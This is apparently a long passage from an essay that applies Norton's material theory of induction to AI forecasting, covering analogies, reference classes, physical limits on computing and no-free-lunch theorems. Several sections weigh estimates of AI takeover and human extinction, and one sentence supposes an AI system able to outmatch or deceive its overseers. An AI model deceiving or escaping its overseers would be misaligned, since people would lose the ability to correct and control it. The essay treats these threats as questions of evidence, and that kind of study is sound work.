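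Suppose that experimenters repeat the trial many times, and the mass always starts to slide after 16.8 seconds. Dawid thinks it would be reasonable to expect 16.8 seconds again. Yet the physics allows any other delay, and no further fact in the example favors this one. If the expectation is reasonable, some good inductions have no local license, though Dawid doesn't deny that many others do.

In *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, William Peden (2021) attributes two replies to Norton. The experimenters might come to doubt that their physics is complete, and then whatever new physics they adopt could license the prediction. If they instead remain certain that it is complete, they have no reason to expect 16.8 seconds. Norton compares them in that case to a gambler who knows that a roulette wheel's spins are independent and so learns nothing about the next spin from a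 long run of black.

Peden rejects the comparison because the gambler knows the probabilities and the experimenters have none. He also denies that the run of results counts against the physics, since the theory did not imply that such a run was unlikely. That objection may be too strict. Real experimenters know a good deal about laboratory equipment that Dawid's story leaves out. They know that a delay that repeats to a tenth of a second usually has a cause, and they would start looking for one.

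Peden's own defense of Norton uses a fact about large samples. Suppose there have been 20,000 trials, and the total number of trials that will ever take place is finite. Consider every possible set of 20,000 trials that one could pick from that total. If a fraction *p* of all trials have some property, the share of these sets in which the fraction lies within *ε* of *p* is approximately

(2/√π) ∫₀^*γ* *e*^(−*t*²) d*t*, where *γ* = *ε*√(*m*/(2*p*(1 − *p*)))

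and *m* is the size of the set. The least favorable value of *p* is one half. With *m* = 20,000 and *ε* = 0.01, *γ* is 2 and the share is 99.5%. So nearly all sets of this size resemble the whole to within one percentage point. Unless the experimenters have some reason to think that their set is unusual, they may infer that it is typical, and that nearly all trials last 16.8 seconds. The next one probably will too.

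Peden argues that this counts as a local license because it depends on a matter of fact, that there is a finite population with at least 20,000 members. He also assumes that "slides after 16.8 seconds" is a respectable scientific property, unlike Goodman's "grue." He concedes that people can dispute what counts as local. The fact he relies on is much less specific than any in Norton's chemical examples, and it would be available for almost any large sample, so someone who believes in universal rules of induction might accept it too.

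Peden admits that Norton's theory still lacks a proper account of what defeats such an inference. Knowing that the sample is biased would clearly defeat it, for example because a dishonest assistant recorded only the trials that fit the pattern.

AI forecasters can rarely use Peden's argument. Their samples are small. If half of a large population has a property, only about 74% of the possible samples of 20 cases, instead of 20,000, come within ten percentage points of that proportion. Forecasters also know that their samples are unusual in one respect, because every system tested so far is earlier than the systems they want to predict.

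### How much checking is enough

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about an induction. In *The Facts of the Matter*, a response to Norton's 2003 paper, Daniel Steel argues that the main disputes between theories of induction are about norms, meaning the proper standards and aims of inductive reasoning. He is sympathetic to Norton's view that different cases call for different methods, but he thinks Norton needs to explain how the features of a case determine which aims and standards to adopt.

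The philosopher Julian Reiss has used an example from statistics to make a similar point. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and someone asks whether this is evidence that it favors heads. If the experimenter had planned to toss it exactly 12 times, a fair coin would give at least nine heads with probability 7.3%. If she had planned to keep tossing until the third tail, a fair coin would give at least nine heads with probability 3.3%. A classical statistician who uses the common 5% threshold will call the result significant under the second plan but not under the first. A standard Bayesian will draw the same conclusion under both plans, because she looks only at how probable each hypothesis makes the actual tosses. The two statisticians agree on what happened and on what the experimenter planned.

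Norton replies to Reiss that neither method should be the default. Facts about the case have to show that a method applies, and they may show that neither does. This is a useful warning against applying either method out of habit, but it doesn't fully answer Steel. One person may want a procedure that seldom raises false alarms over many experiments, and another may want to know how far this one result should change her mind. It is hard to see what fact about the coin would settle which of these they should want.

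Norton allows values a role in how people act on evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. Norton says that the strength of their evidence depended on the physics of neutrons and nuclei, not on how horrible the outcome would be. The horror did affect how sure they needed to be before going ahead.

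Deciding when to stop checking a licensing fact is a choice of this practical kind. A journalist writing about the computers of 2030 could reasonably stop at the argument about heat. A company with the same evidence but much more to lose should also send someone to look at the experimental transistors before it spends billions on a factory that would be worthless if clock speeds tripled.

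## Testing an appeal to historical precedent

People often predict what AI will do from something it resembles. They expect it to spread slowly because electricity did, or to displace humans because humans displaced the mammoths. Philosophers call these inferences by analogy. Norton quotes their form from an old logic textbook: one thing is P, a second thing resembles it in being M, so the second thing is P too.

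Analogies between the moon and the earth have both succeeded and failed. In 1610 Galileo reported moving patches of light and dark on the moon that resembled the shadows of mountains on earth, and he correctly concluded that the moon has mountains. The moon also has broad dark depressions that resemble seas, but this resemblance is misleading because they hold no water. Nineteenth-century physicists made a larger mistake of the same kind. Sound waves need a medium such as air, so they supposed that light waves needed one too, which they called the ether.

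George Joyce, who wrote the textbook, recognized this problem and added that M must be causally connected with P. Norton answers that this condition doesn't rule out the bad cases. Living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but whales have no gills.

### Counting likenesses and differences

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a more detailed template. She looked for a relation in the familiar case, usually causal, that might also hold in the new case. She then weighed the similarities between the two cases against the differences. Norton found no rule in her book for weighing them.

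Paul Bartha's later version allows four kinds of relation, rules out analogies where a known difference blocks the transfer, and grades the rest by several further criteria. Norton considers it the best-developed account, but he thinks that each refinement still leaves something to intuition and that the refinements will never end. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal rule and says he never meant to offer one. He says looser criteria can still help scientists decide which conjectures to pursue.

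Physicists handled a famous analogy differently in the 1930s, when they compared the atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, with an energy proportional to the drop's surface area. The volume of a nucleus is proportional to *A*, the number of protons and neutrons in it, so its surface area is proportional to *A*^(2/3). Physicists therefore guessed that the energy of a nucleus included a term proportional to *A*^(2/3).

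John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed three similarities and two differences between a nucleus and a drop of liquid in their textbook on nuclear physics. One difference was large, because the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics while the molecules in a drop behave classically. They thought the analogy was probably "only very superficial", but they tested it by working out what it implied and comparing that with experiments, rather than by weighing the similarities against the differences.

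The analogy predicted energy levels for excited nuclei that were too far apart, but it worked well for fission. In a nucleus with *Z* protons and mass number *A*, the protons' electrical repulsion should overcome the surface tension once *Z*²/*A* reaches about 42. Uranium-238, at 92²/238 = 35.6, is close enough to this limit that one would expect it to split readily. No one could have learned from a tally of three similarities and two differences that the analogy would work for fission but not for energy levels.

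### The fact of analogy

On Norton's account, a precedent supports a prediction only if some fact covers both cases and is strong enough to license the conclusion about the new one. He calls this the fact of analogy. Like the facts that license other inductive inferences, it differs from case to case, and there is no general principle that things alike in some respects must be alike in others.

Galileo's fact of analogy was that straight rays of sunlight make the moving patterns on the moon, as they make shadows on earth. He had watched the edge of the sunlit region advance, and had seen bright points appear ahead of it, grow, and join it. A ray that lights a peak in this way grazes the moon at the edge of the sunlit region and runs straight on for some distance *d*. If the moon's radius is *R*, Pythagoras's theorem gives the height of the peak as

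√(*R*² + *d*²) − *R*.

Some sunlit peaks were more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge of the sunlit part, so *d* was at least *R*/10 and their height was at least about *R*/200. Galileo estimated that the tallest mountain was four miles high.

The earth plays no part in this calculation. Norton remarks that Galileo could just as well have thought of a person turning their head in a room lit by a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose before the rest of it. Mentioning the earth was a convenient way to describe a property of the moon itself. The risk was that the moon might not have this property. Galileo suspected that a dense substance surrounded the moon and affected its light, and he had to assume that this substance wasn't producing the bright points like a mirage.

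A fact of analogy also has a domain. Engineers use one to estimate how fast a fluid in a pipe loses heat, which is hard to measure, from how much friction slows it, which is easy. If the same eddies carry both heat and momentum to the wall of the pipe, then

*f*/8 = *St*,

where the friction factor *f* measures the loss of momentum and the Stanton number *St* measures the loss of heat. Measurements showed that this is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, and wrong for liquids and for smooth flow. An engineer who wants to know whether the analogy holds for a particular pipe therefore asks what is flowing through it and how.

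### Violins and hydrogen

Bartha's main objection is that scientists often reason by analogy before they have a fact of this kind. Sometimes nobody can say what the fact is, or the only evidence for it is the analogy itself. In other cases the fact is too vague to imply anything about the new case.

He illustrates the lack of independent evidence with the spectrum of hydrogen. Hot hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which show up as separate lines. A violin string also vibrates only at certain frequencies, the whole-number multiples of its lowest one. In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney suggested that hydrogen's lines were likewise the harmonics of some motion in the molecule.

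The numbers were encouraging. Three of the four most easily visible lines have frequencies very close to the ratios 20 to 27 to 32. On the same scale, however, the remaining line falls at 30.24. Johann Balmer found the true pattern in 1885. In modern terms, the frequencies are proportional to

1/4 − 1/*n*²

for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6, and multiplying by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Quantum theory later traced the lines to jumps between energy levels. Nothing in hydrogen vibrates like a string.

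Norton says that an inference resting on a vague fact has no warrant, and his answer also applies to the other two situations. A true fact of analogy would have licensed Stoney's inference even if nobody could state it, but his was false, so the inference was a fallacy even if it looked reasonable at the time.

Bartha thinks the analogy was plausible until the ratios failed. It made sense for physicists in 1871 to look for whole-number ratios, because looking took little effort and they would learn something either way, but they had no good reason to count on finding them. Bartha wants to know which analogies deserve investigation, while Norton wants to know which ones support their conclusions. A precedent for AI may well deserve investigation, but a government that acts on a forecast is relying on the forecast being right.

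Bartha also points out that Galileo had independent evidence for his fact of analogy, because people already knew a good deal about how light casts shadows, while the physicists who studied hydrogen had only the resemblance. Anyone who offers a precedent for AI can likewise look for evidence that the fact of analogy also holds for AI, apart from the resemblance that suggested it.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

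Electricity, computers and the internet are the usual precedents for AI's effect on the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI, like these earlier technologies, will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. Their chief example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized their workers.

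Electricity is a guide to AI only if AI shares the cause of this delay. The fact of analogy would be that most of the gains from a general-purpose technology come only after people and organizations change how they work, and that they change slowly however good the technology is.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two sorts of evidence that this holds for AI. The first is early usage. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that "think" before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. These figures cover the technology's first few years, when one would expect light use whether the delay turned out to be 10 years or 40.

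Their evidence about causes is more useful. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so an AI system can't read it. Where mistakes are costly, people have to test each improvement before they extend it, which is why self-driving cars took more than two decades. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that comes too late to help. We need economics, rather than the history of electricity, to judge whether such bottlenecks will still limit AI when it is much more capable.

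This fact of analogy applies only to changes that people have to make. If AI systems could do the reorganizing themselves, or if new firms built around AI pushed out the old ones, the history of factories would be a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. But they grant that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

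The precedent of slow adoption, like the liquid drop, can support one conclusion and not another. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, that slow adoption supports their view of the job market but not their view of misuse. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI before using it to do harm. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

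*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI continuous with past technologies. That is correct, but the prediction of slow adoption only requires AI to share one cause of delay with electricity, not to resemble it in general. Critics can dispute that shared cause directly.

### Mammoths, inventions and other reference classes

Instead of relying on a single precedent, a forecaster can predict an outcome from how often it occurred in a set of past cases, called a reference class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for two possible results of superhuman AI, which are human extinction and AI control of resources that people would otherwise have. He describes the work as rough and offers its numbers as a starting point.

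The table gives his weighted averages for a 50-year period, except where it shows a range. He doesn't state facts of analogy, so the last two columns give the fact each class would need and how well the evidence supports it.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control | Fact of analogy needed | Evidence that AI shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6.0% | A far more capable newcomer takes what its neighbors need | Depends on what AI systems will pursue |
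| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – | What protects people from these threats also protects them from AI | Weak, since an asteroid doesn't respond to defenses |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% | AI gains resources as organizations have gained them from individuals | Weak, since people run organizations and share in what they own |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% | What limited the effects of earlier inventions also limits AI's | Unclear until someone says what the limit was |
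| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 34–69% | Present trends in accidents and automation extend to much stronger systems | Some for automation, very little for accidents |
| Defective products | 2.3% | – | AI fails catastrophically about as often as cars or drugs have serious defects | Very little, since the defects are of different kinds |

Across the classes, Freitas-Groff estimates the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His range for the share of resources under AI control is 5% to 60%. Part of the spread comes from differences between the classes, but much of it comes from within a single class.

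About half of the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomers, the reference class gives 50%. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven living species of great ape have driven nothing to extinction, so he also divides by eight and gets 6.25%. Dividing by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%, and more fossils would hardly narrow the gap between these figures.

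Choosing among the three figures requires knowing what about humans caused the damage and whether AI will share it. Freitas-Groff suggests that a newcomer expands and uses its surroundings without regard to its neighbors. This describes humans fairly well, but for AI it is a conjecture about what future systems will aim at, and the evidence for or against it has to come from how companies train them. He notes that people may get to design the newcomer this time, a difference that could matter a great deal.

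The figure for extinction by invention depends even less on observation. No invention has yet wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption about unknown frequencies, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is then

0.5/(*n* + 1).

Listing 7 threatening inventions gives an estimate of 6.25%, and listing 81 gives 0.61%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate falls as the list grows, whether or not the added inventions have anything in common with AI.

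Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but thinks it does not defeat the exercise. He says that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least reveals which class someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. He gives the most weight to the arrival of intelligent species.

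On the material theory, a reference class is only as plausible as its fact of analogy. A weighted average across classes can make sense if each class's weight expresses how likely its fact of analogy is to hold for AI, but the weights need evidence, and here they are largely judgments. Research on human forecasters favors starting from a base rate, but it can't determine which one to use when the candidates differ by a factor of thousands.

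How people choose their cases also matters. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matches thirteen dangers of superintelligence with past events in which something similar did serious harm. In a reply to a reader, its author agreed that the essay would have been stronger with examples of successful defenses. A collection of disasters can show that a kind of failure is possible, which is useful against someone who calls it fantasy, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens.

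### "But AI is different"

Some people conclude that AI has no precedents at all. *But AI is Different*, an unsigned essay from 2026, objects that people who hold this view can explain away any evidence against it. If a skeptic points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they answer that a superintelligence would be far more capable and more alien than any slave. If the skeptic says that a shortage of computing hardware holds back self-improvement, they answer that a smarter system would find a way around it. Because nobody has specified the future system, they can suppose it differs from any precedent in whatever way their argument requires. The essay argues that this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%.

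Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar complaint in *AI as Social Technology*. They compare the imagined technology, which is supposed to dissolve every defect of human institutions, to an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent.

*But AI is Different* drew two replies. An AI agent posting as Luci argued that the complaint applies in both directions, since forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is as arbitrary as exempting it from one. A reader accepted history as a guide to how AI will spread, but not to whether it could automate all mental work. Television and the internet didn't do that, but the reader argued that they never had a clear way to do it, whereas AI does.

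The essayist also argues that because historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, predictions about an unprecedented system should do worse. This doesn't follow, because a future event can be easier to predict than a past one is to explain. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they know the facts that govern it, while the causes of a war may stay obscure forever.

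An appeal to failed predictions needs the same care. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output and extended his law of acceleration to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no fact that connected coal mining with the growth of thought. His failure counts against a modern forecast only if that forecast also lacks a fact connecting its evidence to its prediction.

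The complaint identifies a real fault, but rejecting precedents is less drastic than either side tends to suppose, because it removes only the inferences that depended on the likeness. Physicists who gave up the comparison with violins still had their measurements of hydrogen's spectral lines. If someone proves that electricity is no guide to AI, forecasters lose the argument from 40 years of electrification. They keep the argument about heat and leakage in transistors, which never relied on electrification and applies to a superintelligent program as much as to a spreadsheet. A smarter system might redesign a company in an afternoon, but it couldn't get an ordinary transistor at room temperature below the leakage limit.

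Differences are as easy to list as likenesses, and most don't matter. Quantum mechanics governs an atomic nucleus but not a liquid drop, yet the analogy between them still gave a good limit for fission. A difference defeats a precedent when it means the fact of analogy no longer holds in the new case. Rulers controlled coerced populations partly because they had more force and could see what people were doing, so that precedent wouldn't apply to an AI system that could outmatch or deceive its overseers.

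Even if the precedent of coerced populations fails, it doesn't follow that people can't control AI. Similarly, the failure of the violin analogy didn't show that hydrogen's lines follow no simple pattern, and Balmer soon found one. Predicting that people can't control AI requires facts about what such systems would try to do and what could stop them. Without those facts, the evidence supports neither the prediction that people can control AI nor the prediction that they can't, which isn't the same as a 50% chance of each.

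The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, does name a difference that would matter. The group, which forecasts AI progress, expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what it can't do. Events could refute this claim, so it isn't protected from evidence in the way the essayist describes. But even if it comes true, sudden economic change would also require the limits outside the AI systems to loosen. For example, a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however capable the system that designed the drug, unless regulators accept another kind of evidence.

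## Using facts of physics and computation

Physical limits hold for every machine, so a forecaster can't infer from them alone which machines people will build by 2030 and which they will build in 2130 or never. Such facts mostly license inferences about what is possible and where the ceilings are. To predict a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast people are approaching the ceiling, which depends on engineering and economics.

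### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. On the usual reasoning, the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, falls from *k* ln 2 to zero, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. At absolute temperature *T* this means absorbing heat of at least

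*kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A gas with a single molecule gives the same figure. Let the molecule stand for 0 when it is in the left half of a box of volume *V*, and for 1 when it is in the right half. A piston can reset this memory by pushing in from the right until only the left half remains. At constant temperature a one-molecule gas has pressure *kT*/*v* at volume *v*, so the work is

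∫ (*kT*/*v*) d*v*, taken from *V*/2 to *V*, which equals *kT* ln 2,

and all of it ends up as heat.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*. They used lasers to hold a microscopic bead in either of two neighboring traps, then forced it into a chosen trap. The average heat released fell toward *kT* ln 2 as they did so more slowly.

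Norton himself doubts the standard proofs of Landauer's principle. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he argues that uncertainty about which bit a cell holds isn't thermodynamic entropy, and that the proofs ignore the random thermal motion that would disrupt a one-molecule piston. If overcoming that motion makes real computing steps dissipate more energy, *kT* ln 2 still sets a safe upper limit on efficiency, but no computer could get close to it.

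The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At 300 kelvin, that much power would allow at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, a machine running at that speed would need less than a thousandth of the maximum number of erasures. Thermodynamics therefore easily permits a machine as capable and energy-efficient as the brain, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone will build one.

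Cooling the machine doesn't get around the bound. At a low temperature *T*₁, an erasure gives off only *kT*₁ ln 2, but a refrigerator then has to pump this heat out into a room at temperature *T*₂. An ideal refrigerator needs work equal to (*T*₂ − *T*₁)/*T*₁ times the heat it removes, which brings the total back to *kT*₂ ln 2. (Cooling can still help real transistors, which operate far above the bound.)

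There may be another way around Landauer's bound, which applies only to machines that erase information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, by recording its steps and later running them backward to clear the record. If Norton is right about thermal motion, though, such a machine would still have to dissipate energy at each step.

### Ceilings for the chips people actually make

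A ceiling is more informative when it applies to a particular technology. Nearly all computer chips use a transistor design called CMOS. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up the least energy such a chip could use to switch its transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the least it could lose to leakage. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

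At that limit, each operation would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, roughly 74,000 times Landauer's figure for one bit. The estimate is much tighter than Landauer's bound because it relies on more facts, and each of them narrows the domain where the estimate holds. It does not apply to a chip built on some other principle.

Much of the progress in AI chips since 2023 has come from using shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip that year, worked with numbers as short as 8 bits, and its successor, Blackwell, can also use 4-bit numbers. The estimate already assumes 4 bits, so this improvement brought chips closer to the ceiling without raising it.

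A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings. Chips would reach the limit about 19 years after 2023 if efficiency doubled every two and a half years, and about 31 years after 2023 if it doubled every four. The factor of 200 comes from physics, but the doubling time depends on what engineers achieve and what their employers will pay for. A limit on efficiency also does not cap the size of an AI system, because a company can buy more chips and electricity as long as suppliers can provide them.

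Moving data may limit the size of a training run more directly. A large run divides its arithmetic among many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The run works through its examples in batches and changes the model after each batch. Every batch has to pass through the model's layers in order, and then back again, before the next one can start. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic within a layer, but messages between chips still take time. If each update needs at least a time *t*, then a run that lasts a time *D* can do no more than

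(*D*/*t*) × (operations per update).

With *t* at 5 milliseconds, a figure chosen for illustration, a three-month run has time for about 1.6 billion updates.

Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph (2024) worked out such limits in detail in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*. Under their baseline assumptions for a three-month training run, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data at around 10²⁸ total operations, and runs above about 10³¹ become infeasible. The lower figure was about 100 times the largest run at the time, and companies would have reached it in about three years at then-current growth rates.

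The speed of light contributes to *t*, but the least certain part of the estimate is the number of operations per update. A company can raise that number by using larger batches, until the extra examples hardly improve each update. Where that point lies depends on facts about training, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, might allow much larger runs.

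Two developments since 2024 also loosen the limit. Nvidia's standard server in 2024 connected eight chips with its fastest links, and its later systems connect 72. Companies have also shifted more of their training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how its attempts are graded. Separate groups of machines can generate those attempts with little communication between them. A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that data movement would stall AI progress in 2027 would have relied on a short-lived engineering fact, even though physics partly supported it.

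### The brain as an existence proof

People often cite the brain as proof that human-level AI is possible. The core of this argument carries no inductive risk, because whatever exists is possible. The brain is a physical object that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, and it can learn languages, prove theorems and run companies on 20 watts. Matter can therefore do these things without using much power.

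No single brain has the range of expertise that advanced AI would need, but the brains of 10,000 experts from different fields together use 200 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of what a large data center draws. The existence proof therefore extends from one brain to a large group of experts, at least as far as energy is concerned.

Inferring what computers can do from what brains can do requires a fact of analogy, namely that the brain's abilities come from information processing that a chip can also do. The physicist Roger Penrose has denied this since the 1980s, arguing that mathematicians understand proofs through physical processes that no computer can simulate. The evidence against him has grown stronger now that AI systems find original proofs that experts accept. Even if Penrose were right about how people understand mathematics, computers can produce it by other means.

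The brain's existence also doesn't indicate when people will build its equal. For thousands of years before people built an airplane, birds were good evidence that heavy things can fly. Similarly, a single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, using 700 watts. When Nvidia introduced it in 2022, nobody could load a program onto it that did what a person does. Carlsmith's estimate was conditional on having the right software, and people can't learn how to write that software just from knowing that the brain exists.

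### Consistent with the laws, or supported by evidence

The claim that superintelligence is possible goes further, since a superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No brain does that, so there is no existence proof. People who make the claim usually add that no law of physics forbids it.

On the account most philosophers of physics use, something is physically possible according to a theory if it is consistent with the theory's laws. Norton thinks this kind of possibility is worth little. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (Gyenis 2025) sets out Norton's alternative. Norton calls a claim empirically possible only if the actual evidence gives it positive inductive support, and empirically necessary if the evidence is strong enough to compel it.

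The two standards can give very different answers. In one of Gyenis's examples, his partner is asleep beside him. Quantum mechanics gives an extremely small but nonzero probability that two seconds later the partner will be levitating above the bed. Levitation is therefore consistent with the laws, but nothing in the evidence supports it. Similarly, Newton's laws permit a mass to slide off Norton's dome without a push, but the example needs a perfect surface that can exert any force, and solid-state physics gives strong evidence that no such surface exists. A completely empty universe is consistent with the laws of every fundamental theory since the seventeenth century, but any evidence at all counts against it.

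Norton's standard also differs from saying that something is possible "for all anyone knows". A person with no evidence can't rule anything out, so in that sense everything is possible for them. Norton's definition requires supporting evidence, so a lack of evidence can't make something empirically possible.

Gyenis largely agrees with Norton but objects to his claim that the physical possibilities science discovers "are empirical possibilities". He argues that this can't be true of physical possibility as philosophers normally define it, citing the empty universe as a counterexample. He adds that nobody can gather evidence for the laws alone, since every experiment happens in a particular place and also reveals what that place contains. People using the word "possible" should therefore say which kind of possibility they mean.

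As far as anyone knows, no law forbids superintelligence. But no law forbids the levitating sleeper either, so this is only weak evidence for superintelligence. Some other evidence comes from the brain's limitations. Signals in nerve fibers travel at about 120 meters per second at most, while signals in wires are more than a million times faster. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which limits the size of the brain. These limits come from human bodies, so they give no reason to think that human ability is close to the maximum for machines. They support superintelligence only if greater speed and size bring greater ability, and scaling laws are relevant to part of that claim.

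AI systems have also outdone the best experts on particular problems, including one in the theory of algorithms that specialists had worked on for decades. This strongly supports the claim that machines can outdo top experts at some intellectual work, and more weakly supports the claim that one system could do so at nearly all of it. On Norton's account, support comes in degrees, so superintelligence in the broad sense counts as empirically possible, but how well supported it is depends on what the speaker takes the word to include. For example, the further claim that the system would design a working molecular factory within a week needs separate evidence about molecular factories.

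Empirical possibility changes as evidence comes in. In 1850 nothing supported the idea of an atomic bomb, so on Norton's definition it wasn't empirically possible, yet a bomb destroyed Hiroshima 95 years later. His definition is consistent with this because he doesn't equate a lack of support with impossibility. He gives up the rule of ordinary modal logic that if something isn't possible, its opposite is necessary. To say that superintelligence is impossible, a skeptic would need evidence that compels that conclusion, not just gaps in the evidence for superintelligence.

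Many claims about advanced AI are conditional, such as claims about what would happen if companies automated AI research. Norton allows for hypothetical and counterfactual possibilities, which replace part of the actual evidence with a supposition, and Gyenis combines these into what he calls conditional inductive possibility. The remaining evidence must still be rich enough to license inferences. A scenario that changes one fact about research and keeps everything known about factories, chips and clinical trials can meet this requirement, but a scenario that replaces nearly all the evidence with imagination can't, even if it breaks no law of physics.

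### Learning without a free lunch

A theorem can license an inference about a real system only if the system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Whether it does is a factual question, even though the theorem itself can't turn out false in the way that an empirical generalization can.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning in the 1990s. Wolpert took them to mean that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average, which might lead someone to conclude that no general-purpose learning system could ever exist.

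Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the theorems with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms, where an algorithm is any rule that assigns a prediction to each possible record so far. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm is wrong half the time on average, so predicting from the past is no better than tossing a coin.

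The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on assuming that all histories are equally likely. After two tasty breakfasts, two histories remain, one where the third is tasty and one where it isn't, and the assumption gives them equal probability. It therefore makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the assumption unmotivated and say it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

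Suppose instead that the cook is the same each day, so that each breakfast is like the one before with probability 0.9. The first breakfast is still a coin toss. An algorithm that always predicts a repeat of yesterday is now wrong 23% of the time on average, and one that always predicts a change is wrong 77% of the time. The fact about the cook makes the first algorithm better. In a kitchen where two cooks take turns, the ranking could be reversed.

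Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept that no algorithm that uses data alone can succeed in every possible situation, and that any such algorithm has a built-in bias toward some conclusions. Norton makes much the same point about universal rules of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on philosophers who hold that induction is local, and they add that many standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data. A model here is a set of hypotheses that the user considers suitable for the problem. Learning theorists can then prove that an algorithm does well relative to whichever model the user supplies. This justifies choosing the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training data over the one that makes the most, but it doesn't show that the user picked a good model, because whether a model is good depends on the subject.

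The theorems therefore can't support a prediction that AI will fall short of human ability. People also base their guesses on past experience, and averaged over all conceivable histories, those guesses would be no better than chance. If human learning works because the actual world has suitable regularities, machines can use those regularities too. Whether a particular kind of machine will find them depends on its design and training.

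### When a hardness hypothesis fails

Computation also seems to set another kind of ceiling, because some problems might take any AI system too long to solve, however capable it becomes. Complexity theorists have proved few such limits for ordinary computers, so they usually rely on hypotheses, and several of the best known turned out to be false in the fall of 2026.

One of them concerned 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. A textbook algorithm takes about *n*² steps. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount.

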